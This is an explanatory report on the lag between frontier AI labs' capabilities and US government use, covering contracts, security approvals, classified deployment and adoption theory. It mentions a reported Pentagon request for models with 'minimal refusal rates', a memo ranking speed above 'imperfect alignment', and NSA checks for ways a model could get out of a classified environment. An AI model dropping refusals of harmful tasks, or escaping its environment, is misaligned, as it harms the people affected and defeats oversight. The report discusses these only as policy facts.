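# How quickly a government can put a private lab's AI lead to use

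## What is the gap between a lab's lead and a state's power?

Private companies build the most capable AI models. In the United States the main companies are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which a 2025 executive order also calls the Department of War) has used models from all four. But a model's abilities help a state only once its intelligence analysts, targeting staff and procurement officers, and eventually the industries it depends on, use the model in their work, and getting to that point takes time.

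In September 2026, a US official who pays for Claude, Anthropic's model, at home said that 20 minutes with it there yields as much work as four hours on government systems, a factor of twelve, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). This is one person's rough estimate, and the two settings may not have run the same model, since the Pentagon was then in the last weeks of moving its classified systems from Anthropic's models to those of other labs. But the reasons the official gave have little to do with which model is better. The official had access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models for unclassified work, but could not use it inside an email inbox. The portal also had no API (the interface through which other software can call a model) and no way to build agents, which are programs that let a model carry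 out a task over many steps.

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading lab's *capability lead* is the time a rival lab would need to match its current capability. The *conversion lag* is the time between a lab having a capability and a state institution using it in real work. A state's *fielded lead* is how much earlier it uses a capability than a rival state does. The conversion lags in both states determine how much of the capability lead becomes a fielded lead.

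### Five stages from contract to changed work

A government institution adopts a model in roughly five stages. The stages overlap, and two offices in one department can be at different stages with the same model, so it helps to define when each stage is complete.

1. Access: the institution gets the legal right and the technical means to use the model. This is finished when a signed agreement covers the intended uses and staff can actually reach the model.
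2. Security approval: an official formally accepts the security risk of running the model on a government network, a decision called an authorization to operate. This is finished when the acceptance covers the network where the work happens. For much military and intelligence work that means a classified network, which the government keeps apart from the public internet, so approval for an unclassified portal doesn't count.
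3. Connection to data and tools: engineers link the model to the institution's records and software. This is finished when the model can read what a given job requires and act in the programs that staff already use for it.
4. Regular use: the people who do the job turn to the model as a matter of routine. This is finished when losing the model would disrupt their week. A large number of people who have logged in once is not enough.
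5. Reorganised work: the institution changes who does what, in what order and with what training, because the model is there. This is finished when going back to the old way would itself take a reorganisation.

The conversion lag, as defined above, ends when a government starts using the AI regularly. But much of the benefit may come only when it reorganises its work around the AI, which is one reason estimates of how long adoption takes differ so much.

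The official with the inbox had access and security approval for unclassified work but got stuck at the connection to data and tools. The Pentagon's own target would not help much with that. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the target in the department's January 2026 strategy, which is to work with vendors at a pace that allows the newest models to go into service within 30 days of public release. That period leaves out the time a lab has a capability before releasing the model, and it ends at deployment, so the department could meet the target every time while the official still had no agents.

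Even deployment in 30 days is far from normal practice. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a single authorization to operate takes 12 to 18 months, a pace that suits systems that rarely change. They add that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with equipment vendors never secured the rights, a problem that no security approval can fix. Leaders have known about the data problem for some time. An order from May 2021 required the department's components to catalogue their data, and in the January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) gave them 30 days to hand over up-to-date catalogues.

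Pentagon adoption of AI for regular use was still under 50% in June 2026, after a reported 1,775% rise in AI use (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*).

Evidence is mixed on how quickly the military can reorganise its work. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, notes that the Army began work on replacing its fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run in 2013 and settled on a new one in June 2025. He infers that changing how the military fights will be harder still. But in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) describe a program to modernise military operations centres that produced a first working version in 18 months and was deployed globally six months later. They credit the speed to changing the technology and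 the working process together. Plumb used to run the office that led the program, so the account is not neutral, but it does suggest that such changes need not take twelve years. The program also had senior leaders working directly with its users, which most offices waiting for an AI tool do not have.

### The missing step in arguments about AI progress

Many arguments about fast AI progress go from "a US company is ahead" to "the United States is ahead" without showing how one leads to the other. Sometimes this is just loose phrasing. When the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "tapping into America's commercial genius", as if it were already available to the government. But careful arguments can make the same leap. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023), Schneider and Mittelsteadt noted that models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta outperformed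 their Chinese rivals, and treated this as an American lead. They also argued that the lead would probably not last, and that the real bottleneck was getting AI out of the labs and into firms, schools and government offices.

The inference from a lab's lead to a state's power needs at least two more premises. The first is that the US government can put the leading model to real work on terms that both it and the company accept. The second is that it can do so before a rival government does the same with an equally good model. Neither follows from a benchmark score. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* argues that the United States will not win simply because OpenAI's models beat the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2 on capability tests. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2026) goes further and calls any lab's edge in model performance "likely ephemeral".

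The gap matters more if AI progress is fast. Suppose labs release a better model every four months and an agency takes a year to approve one. The agency then works with a model about three generations old. If the labs speed up, it falls further behind in capability even though its lag in months stays the same. Kane and Chaudhry report a similar problem, in which the version under security review is often obsolete before the paperwork clears. But fast progress also makes each month of lead worth more. A six-month capability lead could be a very large advantage for a government that puts new models to work in weeks, but close to worthless for one that takes two years and has a quicker rival.

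### Horowitz: money and organisational change

Political scientists have studied the general problem for much longer than there have been chatbots. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, set out what he calls adoption-capacity theory in a book on how new ways of fighting spread, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Two things govern how fast an innovation spreads and who takes it up. Financial intensity is roughly what each unit costs, and it tends to be lower where a commercial market exists. Organizational capital is the capacity of an institution to change itself. In the version that Lin-Greenberg (2024) teaches in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, an institution has more of it if it is young, defines its central task broadly and is open to experiment. The more of either an innovation demands, the slower it spreads. Crossing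 the two gives four cases:

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical warfare | Low | Low | Fast, with a short advantage for the first user |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Medium, tends to favour existing powers |
| Blitzkrieg | Low | High | Medium, can upset the ranking of powers |
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Slow, with a long advantage for the first user |

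The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but other countries got most of the power from it. British officers were the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and they saw the carrier as a platform for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used algorithms to sort through drone footage, was comparatively easy to adopt because it did not threaten high-status jobs or change the structure of the armed services. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, would have done both, and the US military did not fund its production. The theory implies that money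 is a minor obstacle to adopting frontier models, at least for a government that buys access instead of training its own. Uses that help people do their present jobs should spread quickly, while those that require new specialties, new promotion paths or fewer pilots should spread slowly, and slowest of all in a military that already considers itself the best.

The theory also implies that if military AI stays close to civilian AI, rivals should catch up quickly and the first user should gain little, because commercial technology spreads widely. Horowitz also considered the opposite outcome, in which the cost of computing power or the need for specialised military research keeps most countries from acquiring military AI.

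Suicide terrorism is one of the book's main cases, an innovation that costs little but requires a lot of organisational change. Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed this case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and found that it did not support the theory once they corrected problems in the research design. Instead, groups that fought states with powerful conventional forces were more likely to use suicide attacks. They also argued that a group's size is a better proxy for organisational flexibility than its age, which Horowitz had used, and repeated the point in a later exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF.

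This does not refute the carrier case, and terrorist groups are very different from defence ministries. But it does show that the theory leaves out how badly the adopter needs the innovation. An army that is losing may reorganise in months. Steckler expects that a total war with a peer such as China would lower most, but not all, of the barriers to military AI.

In Texas National Security Review's podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz said that the Pentagon "has been slow to scale" even AI uses with proven results. If some of those uses are cheap and disrupt nobody's career, cost and organisational upheaval can't fully explain the delay. Contracts and security approval can also hold up a tool, even one that everybody wants.

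### Ding: spreading a technology over inventing it

According to the Elliott School's summary of the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies across their economies. Ding gives less weight to which state had them first. The argument is about general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. These keep improving and have uses almost everywhere, but they bring their full benefits only after much else has changed around them.

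Electricity shows how long it can take to reorganise work around a new technology. Industry got its first practical dynamos in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Replacing a factory's central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, applied the idea to armed forces. They expect the military effects of a general-purpose technology to be broad and slow to arrive, and to favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Russia was a pioneer in jamming enemy radio in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak and it never gained as much from military electrification as Britain did. Russian electricity output per person did not reach Britain's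 1910 level until 1930.

Applied to frontier models, the theory predicts a long lag before the largest effects, and an advantage for the country with the most engineers, firms and agencies that know how to use AI. Which country has the top lab matters little under this theory. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Even with a long lag, the United States could keep a lasting advantage if China's lag is longer.

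Ding and Dafoe also dispute the idea that commercial technology evens out military power between states. They argue that a military has not electrified just because it has bought one dynamo. Much of their disagreement with Horowitz is about which stage counts as adoption.

Access to good models can spread around the world in months, as in Horowitz's levelling scenario, while work is reorganised only in countries with the people to do it. Ding and Dafoe note that levelling was only one of the scenarios Horowitz considered.

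The main objection to Ding comes from an older view of how great powers rise. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, sums it up as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". On this view, the country that pioneers the key industries pulls ahead early. For AI, the objection is strongest where a small group can use a model to great effect without waiting for anyone else to change. Nuclear weapons mattered at once, without having to spread through the economy. If a frontier model let a few dozen specialists break into an adversary's networks, a lead of several months could count even if the rest of the government did not yet have a chatbot. Ding's theory fits better where the gain depends on thousands of units working differently, as in logistics, maintenance or arms production. Steckler's findings fall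 somewhere in between. AI tools that consist only of software are simpler to build and scale than autonomous drones, but they too face technical limits, institutional inertia and the work of integrating them into existing systems.

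## How does a government get access to a lab's best models?

A US agency can buy a frontier model in four main ways. It can run an ordinary procurement, sign a prototype agreement outside the usual rules, get the model through a contractor or cloud company it already pays, or order it under a price deal that covers the whole government. These are listed roughly from slowest to fastest. The faster ways save time mostly because someone else has already settled the terms, or because the agency leaves some terms out, which sometimes causes it problems later.

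### Ordinary contracts and the budget cycle

Most federal buying follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook for how an agency defines what it needs, invites offers, picks a winner and oversees the work. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a contract under these rules can take two years to award, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. They blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can take up to a year. They said that at this pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation. The two-year figure is one department's estimate of how long an award can take, not an average.

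If a contract takes two years to award, the model that the agency specified at the start will be well out of date. Agencies can partly avoid this by buying AI as a service, as most in GAO's sample did, because the vendor can then update the model under the same contract. They still have to wait for the award before they get the first model.

The long process does give an agency the chance to write down what it needs, and gaps in a contract can become obstacles once people try to use the product. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, could not share an AI tool's damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. The Pentagon first funded Maven, its drone-footage program, without well-defined requirements so that it could get the tools quickly. It later could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the work depended on.

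An agency also needs money before it can sign a contract, and the Pentagon plans its spending far ahead. In a memo of 9 January 2026, summarised by Holland & Knight, the Pentagon told its acquisition executives to set aside funds for rapid upgrades such as new software, starting with the fiscal 2028 budget. That fiscal year starts on 1 October 2027, almost 21 months after the memo. For the near term, the Pentagon planned to draw on a budget reserve and on a 2025 spending law that, by GAO's count, gave about $1.7 billion to AI across the whole government. A program office that finds a useful model between budgets has to compete for such funds or take money from something else.

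### Prototype agreements and the 2025 awards

Congress lets some agencies sign *other transaction agreements*, which mostly fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Pentagon can use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The Department of Homeland Security's authority to sign them lapsed in October 2024, and almost a year later the department was still asking Congress to restore it.

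Other transaction agreements suit companies that don't usually sell to governments, because the two sides can negotiate who owns what and the company may not need to set up a special government accounting system. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. These decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract rules, and they preferred agreements that were flexible and quick to award. Bowne concluded that the Pentagon should use other transactions more.

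The drawback is that the parties to an other transaction have only the terms they negotiated, while an ordinary contract comes with standard clauses and a legal process for disputes, as the procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. This matters mainly when the parties disagree. A deal can be fast when both sides want it. Tillipman notes that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated one in a few days in February 2026, though OpenAI did not say what type of contract it was, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "rushed".

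The Pentagon used prototype agreements of this kind for its 2025 awards to all four leading US labs, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's began on 16 June. Those to Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in mid-July, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced all four together. The labs were to build prototypes, including agents, for combat and office work. CDAO presented the awards as proof that the Pentagon can buy new technology as fast as it develops, but did not say when it had started the process.

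The Pentagon committed far less money than the ceilings allowed. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists $1,999,998 for OpenAI at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. By 31 March 2026 the total had grown by one dollar, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Anthropic's agreement started with the same amount, and so did Google's, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). The fourth award, also for $1,999,998 at signing, went to AIQ Phase LLC, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). CDAO named only four labs, so xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase.

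Two million dollars would pay for a handful of engineers for a year. A lesser-known OpenAI agreement with US Cyber Command, from October 2025, committed $3.5 million for training on an AI platform, according to HigherGov. Total spending on the four labs was probably higher, because public records may leave out classified work and Pentagon offices also pay for models through other companies' contracts. But the awards themselves look like permission to experiment, with an option to spend much more if the experiments went well.

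In September 2026, The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract records, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, that made clearer what the Pentagon asked for in return. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the labs agreed to do much more than sell software. They agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses from logistics to intelligence and combat. These prototypes later became the basis for the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. All four agreements also provide for the lab and the department to share information with each other.

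The engineers may affect the conversion lag more than the software does. A model has to be connected to military data and adapted to a particular job, and few people outside the labs know the models as well as their engineers do. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the terms had engineers working "in lockstep" with the department. She was worried about surveillance and killing, but such close work is also a reason to expect faster progress than a software licence alone would bring.

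*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an expanded version of the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI. It includes a request for technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would seldom turn down a task. A separate document shows that both sides signed an expanded version on 6 February 2026. OpenAI says that the released text was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract leaves it out. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

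It is therefore unclear whether the clause ever had force. But OpenAI says the department proposed it, so there is little doubt that the Pentagon wanted it. The practical reason is that an analyst with a signed contract, a login and a security approval still gets nothing from a model that declines the task.

### Through a contractor, or for a dollar

A government can also use a lab's model without a direct agreement with the lab. When CDAO announced the 2025 awards, it listed several other places where staff could use recent models, including an Army workspace run on Ask Sage's software. Staff could also use them in Advana, the Pentagon's main data platform, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software for intelligence and targeting. Anthropic says its earliest national security deployments came more than a year before its own Pentagon agreement. Tillipman writes that by March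 2026 Claude was running on classified networks inside Maven.

Getting a model through an existing contractor is quick because the contract is already in place, and often so are the security approval and the connection to the agency's data. Sometimes the agency gets AI without asking for it. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot the vendor had added. The Government Accountability Office notes that agencies can receive upgrades faster this way, but that without contract terms about AI they risk unexpected costs and a model that becomes less reliable over time.

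The government also has less control over the terms when a model runs inside a contractor's platform. The rights and restrictions may be spread over several contracts, including a private one between the lab and the contractor, so the lab's direct agreement with the government may not settle what officials can do with the model. Neither side has much reason to clarify this until a problem arises.

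Price deals are quicker still for an agency that needs only a standard product. GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to negotiate terms once for every agency. On 6 August, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA (2025) offered Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. Google signed in August too, and on 25 September GSA (2025) added xAI's Grok at $0.42 per organisation, with the longest term of the four deals. GSA had deals with all four labs within six months of launching the program.

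At these prices, cost explains almost none of the delay in getting a basic chatbot, as Horowitz's theory would predict. The labs may not keep prices this low. GSA officials told GAO that new versions of models often cost much more, and that they test models to see whether the improvement is worth the price. Specialised military AI can cost far more. One vendor wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI targeting in a new infantry combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and the Army refused.

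An agency that orders from an existing contract has less say over its terms. FEMA used one to buy a tool that helps local governments draft disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed the agency's deadlines. Officials then found that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Under White House guidance, an agency also needs an authorization to operate before it deploys an AI system, so even a one-dollar order doesn't give staff immediate access to the model.

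### The January 2026 order to go faster

In the Pentagon's strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth tried to deal with several of these delays at once by making deployment within 30 days of a model's public release "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". CDAO has to arrange a delivery schedule with vendors that makes this possible. A lab that is slow to prepare its models for government use could now lose a contract to a rival that has a slightly weaker model but delivers faster. Buyers also have to weigh speed against at least one other "primary" criterion in the memo, a set of benchmarks for whether models give objective answers.

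A buying criterion can only put pressure on the seller. A lab can have a government version ready on release day, but an official, not the vendor, still has to accept the security risk. To address obstacles within the government, Hegseth set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that are not in statute. If the obstacle is a law, the board can only escalate the problem. The memo also calls for offices to quickly accept one another's authorizations to operate, so that they don't each have to repeat the review.

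The data rule puts the burden of justification on the office that refuses to share, which reverses a common default. When an office refuses a data request from CDAO, it has seven days to justify itself to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who then fixes the problem or takes it to the Deputy Secretary. This makes stalling riskier for a reluctant office, but the memo sets no deadline for handing over the data. The rule also does nothing about data that the Pentagon never secured the rights to.

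Hegseth also wanted to measure speed, so CDAO must track how quickly seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, deploy new tools and complete a cycle of work, and report the figures to the Deputy Secretary every month. People from the organisation due to use each project's tools had six months to give a first demonstration of them. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much the tools are used and how they affect the mission. Use is much easier to measure than effect, so the projects may focus on increasing logins.

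The memo says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It gave the department 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts, and this demand led to the break with Anthropic within weeks.

### Models that labs have not released

The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released, and the 30-day target does not cover those.

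The 2025 agreements gave the Pentagon some warning of upcoming models. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes a clause under which the labs provide "risk forecasting", so that the department can understand the risks of near-term models and "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Forecasts also don't give an agency a model to use, though they can help it plan for one and so shorten its lag.

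Government testers can run some models before release. The main civilian testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works through voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). These cover tests before and after release. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

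A second channel goes through the security agencies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up classified tests of how well models can hack. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. Security agencies build the tests and set a classified threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models pass it and so count as "covered frontier models".
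3. Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts of the executive order had asked for 90 days. Participation is voluntary, but the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider leaving room for the 30 days in their release schedules.

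Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. The White House had finalised the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but still hadn't published it more than a month later (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Federation of American Scientists criticises the order because the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, and because there are no public criteria for who can be a trusted partner. Lines of authority also seem to be shifting. In November, PBS News reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026).

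Britain's experience shows how weak voluntary access can be for a foreign government. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to give it their new ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The US government had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The labs may now share their models with Britain again if they choose to.

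Early access also lets testers measure what a model can do, but an intelligence analyst or a logistics officer needs it connected to their files to use it for work. The NSA is the most likely exception, since it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking and has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos. For most other offices, 30 days is too short to make much difference. If security approval takes the 12 to 18 months that Kane and Chaudhry describe, an office that began the approval process on the first day of early access would still have at least 11 months left when the 30 days ended.

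## What does it take to run a model on a classified network?

Once an agency has a contract, someone still has to install the model on computers that the agency can trust with its data. An unclassified chatbot can run in a commercial data centre with extra protections, but secret work needs a data centre on a classified network. Engineers have to bring in a copy of the model, run it on the hardware already there, and repeat the process when the lab releases a better model.

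### The approvals, in order

Most cloud services start with FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program), which sets common security rules for the cloud services that federal agencies use. An independent assessor tests the service against a list of controls, which cover things like how it encrypts data and how fast the company fixes flaws. The list has 156 controls for the least sensitive data and 410 for the most sensitive. The controls mostly concern the service around the model, so a chatbot can pass even if it gives poor answers.

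The Pentagon adds its own scale, the Impact Levels. IL2 is for public and low-sensitivity data. IL4 and IL5 are for *controlled unclassified information*, which Military Times (2026) defines as sensitive government information that isn't classified but needs specific safeguards. IL5 is stricter than IL4. IL6 is for secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

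A model on its way to a secret network usually goes through these steps, some of which can overlap:

1. The company that hosts the model gets a FedRAMP authorization for its cloud service.
2. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared network, reviews the service for a particular Impact Level and grants a provisional authorization. Pentagon offices may then build on the service.
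3. An official in the organisation that will use the model reviews the whole system, including its users and its connections to other software, and signs an authorization to operate.
4. Engineers copy the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) onto the isolated network, check that nobody has altered the files on the way, and install them.
5. Testers try out the installed copy, and administrators open accounts for staff.
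6. When the lab releases a new version, the engineers and testers repeat steps 4 and 5. The official from step 3 decides how much of the earlier review still holds.

Another agency's approval can save a lot of work in the first three steps. Since 2022, federal law has required agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is good enough for their use. DISA can draw on the same evidence, and an official can accept tests that another office has already run. But that official still has to accept the risk of connecting the model to their own office's data. An approval for a commercial service also can't cover a copy in a top-secret data centre, where the hardware and administrators are different. Steps 4 and 5 are physical work on a particular network, so approvals from elsewhere can't replace them.

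Even at IL5, engineers have to build a separate environment for controlled unclassified information because it cannot go into a commercial model, a US defence official told Nextgov/FCW (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). A former official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing power, keep track of users and their different security conditions, gather the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. While DISA builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

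Updating a model is harder on an isolated network than on the internet. A lab can replace the model behind a commercial chatbot overnight, and most users won't have to do anything. On an isolated network, each new version of the model requires a new delivery, as does each fix to a safety filter or to the software that runs the model. The lab also can't monitor remotely for failures, because the questions and answers are classified.

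Labs have their own reason to be careful, because they are being asked to put a copy of their most valuable property, the model's weights, in a building that someone else runs. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank work on AI security. The top ten items included two ways to protect weights on someone else's hardware. One is confidential computing, which shields a model's components while it runs, and the other is a tamper-proof module to hold the weights. Both are listed as work still to do, which suggests that labs can't yet rely on either.

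### How old a model is when it arrives

Agencies rarely publish the date a classified system started running, so few complete measurements exist of the time from public release to government use. Two early examples come from 2024. In May, Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret cloud for US intelligence agencies, about 14 months after OpenAI released the model, and the agencies still had to test and accredit it. In November, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's platform at IL6. The newest model family on offer was Claude 3.5, whose first model had come out that June.

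GPT-5.4 reached one government platform within about three months of its release and another after nearly six. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*). Federal staff could use it on Amazon's government cloud by early June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). It reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, and an OpenAI source told DefenseScoop which version it was (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

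| Model | Public release | Government use | Delay | Security level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | May 2024, before accreditation | About 14 months | Top secret | Microsoft |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 140 days | IL6 (secret) | Anthropic and Palantir |
| Claude Mythos | Not yet public on 1 May 2026 | Reported at the NSA by 1 May 2026 | Below zero | Undisclosed | Breaking Defense |
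| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | Early June 2026, Amazon's government cloud | About 3 months | Unclassified | Nolan; Nextgov/FCW |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026, GenAI.mil | 179 days | IL5 | Nolan; DefenseScoop |

Five cases are too few to show a trend, and they probably make the government look faster than it is, because companies announce deployments that worked and say little about those that stalled. The cases also track only the time until a model became available, not the time until it was in regular use.

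Still, the delays don't rise with the level of secrecy. Claude reached a secret environment in 2024 faster than ChatGPT reached an unclassified portal in 2026. The most likely reason is that Claude went into Palantir's existing environment, while OpenAI needed a new one that could serve the whole department. Google may have had a similar advantage on GenAI.mil, since it sells its own government cloud. Its Gemini for Government was approved for controlled unclassified information when the portal opened in December 2025. The launch announcement did not include a version number, so there is no way to work out how old that model was.

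The NSA reportedly had Mythos before the public did, but it isn't clear whether the agency ran it on a classified network or used some form of early access. The two involve very different amounts of work.

### ChatGPT's 203 days

When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, officials said that other companies' models would soon join Gemini. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would supply a custom version of its chatbot. The Pentagon's announcement that day gave no time frame. Engineers began the work that month. In mid-June Mohammed Husain, who leads OpenAI's delivery of cyber projects, said the company expected to make a broader announcement in early July. But judging by *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), the new models were still only planned on 2 July. ChatGPT became available on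 31 August, 203 days after the February announcement and roughly eight weeks after OpenAI's target.

The version that opened was GPT-5.4, which was then 179 days old, almost six times the Pentagon's 30-day target. OpenAI had at least two newer numbered versions by then. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on 4 August that one of them, GPT-5.6, was available through the FedRAMP-authorized ChatGPT Enterprise. For at least four weeks, civil servants with the right subscription could therefore use a newer OpenAI model than anyone on the Pentagon's portal.

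GPT-5.4 did not exist when OpenAI made its February announcement, so the team must have started building the environment for an earlier model, or for no particular model, and added GPT-5.4 later. This suggests that most of the 203 days were spent building the environment, which the Pentagon has to do only once. If so, 203 days is a poor guide to how long later versions will take. An OpenAI source told DefenseScoop in August that GPT-5.6 would come to the portal "soon". Its arrival date would be a much better guide than ChatGPT's opening date to the delay that remains once the environment is built.

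Nobody has publicly explained why the launch slipped from July to the end of August. The Pentagon had promised xAI's Grok for "early 2026", but it opened on the same day as ChatGPT. Two companies with separate engineering teams are unlikely to finish on the same day by chance. Both may have been waiting for the same reviewers or the same piece of Pentagon infrastructure, or officials may have held one back to announce them together.

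Users also did not get the full commercial product. The Department of War said that ChatGPT Mil centres on chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks, with other features to come over time. The department has a good reason to start with unclassified access. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for an organisation with three million staff.

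### Did classified approval fall to three months?

In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, through Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic then made finding alternatives urgent. By 7 March, the Pentagon had brought in OpenAI and xAI and was trying to add Google, Fortune (2026) reported. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said engineers were working to put alternative models into government-controlled environments, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*.

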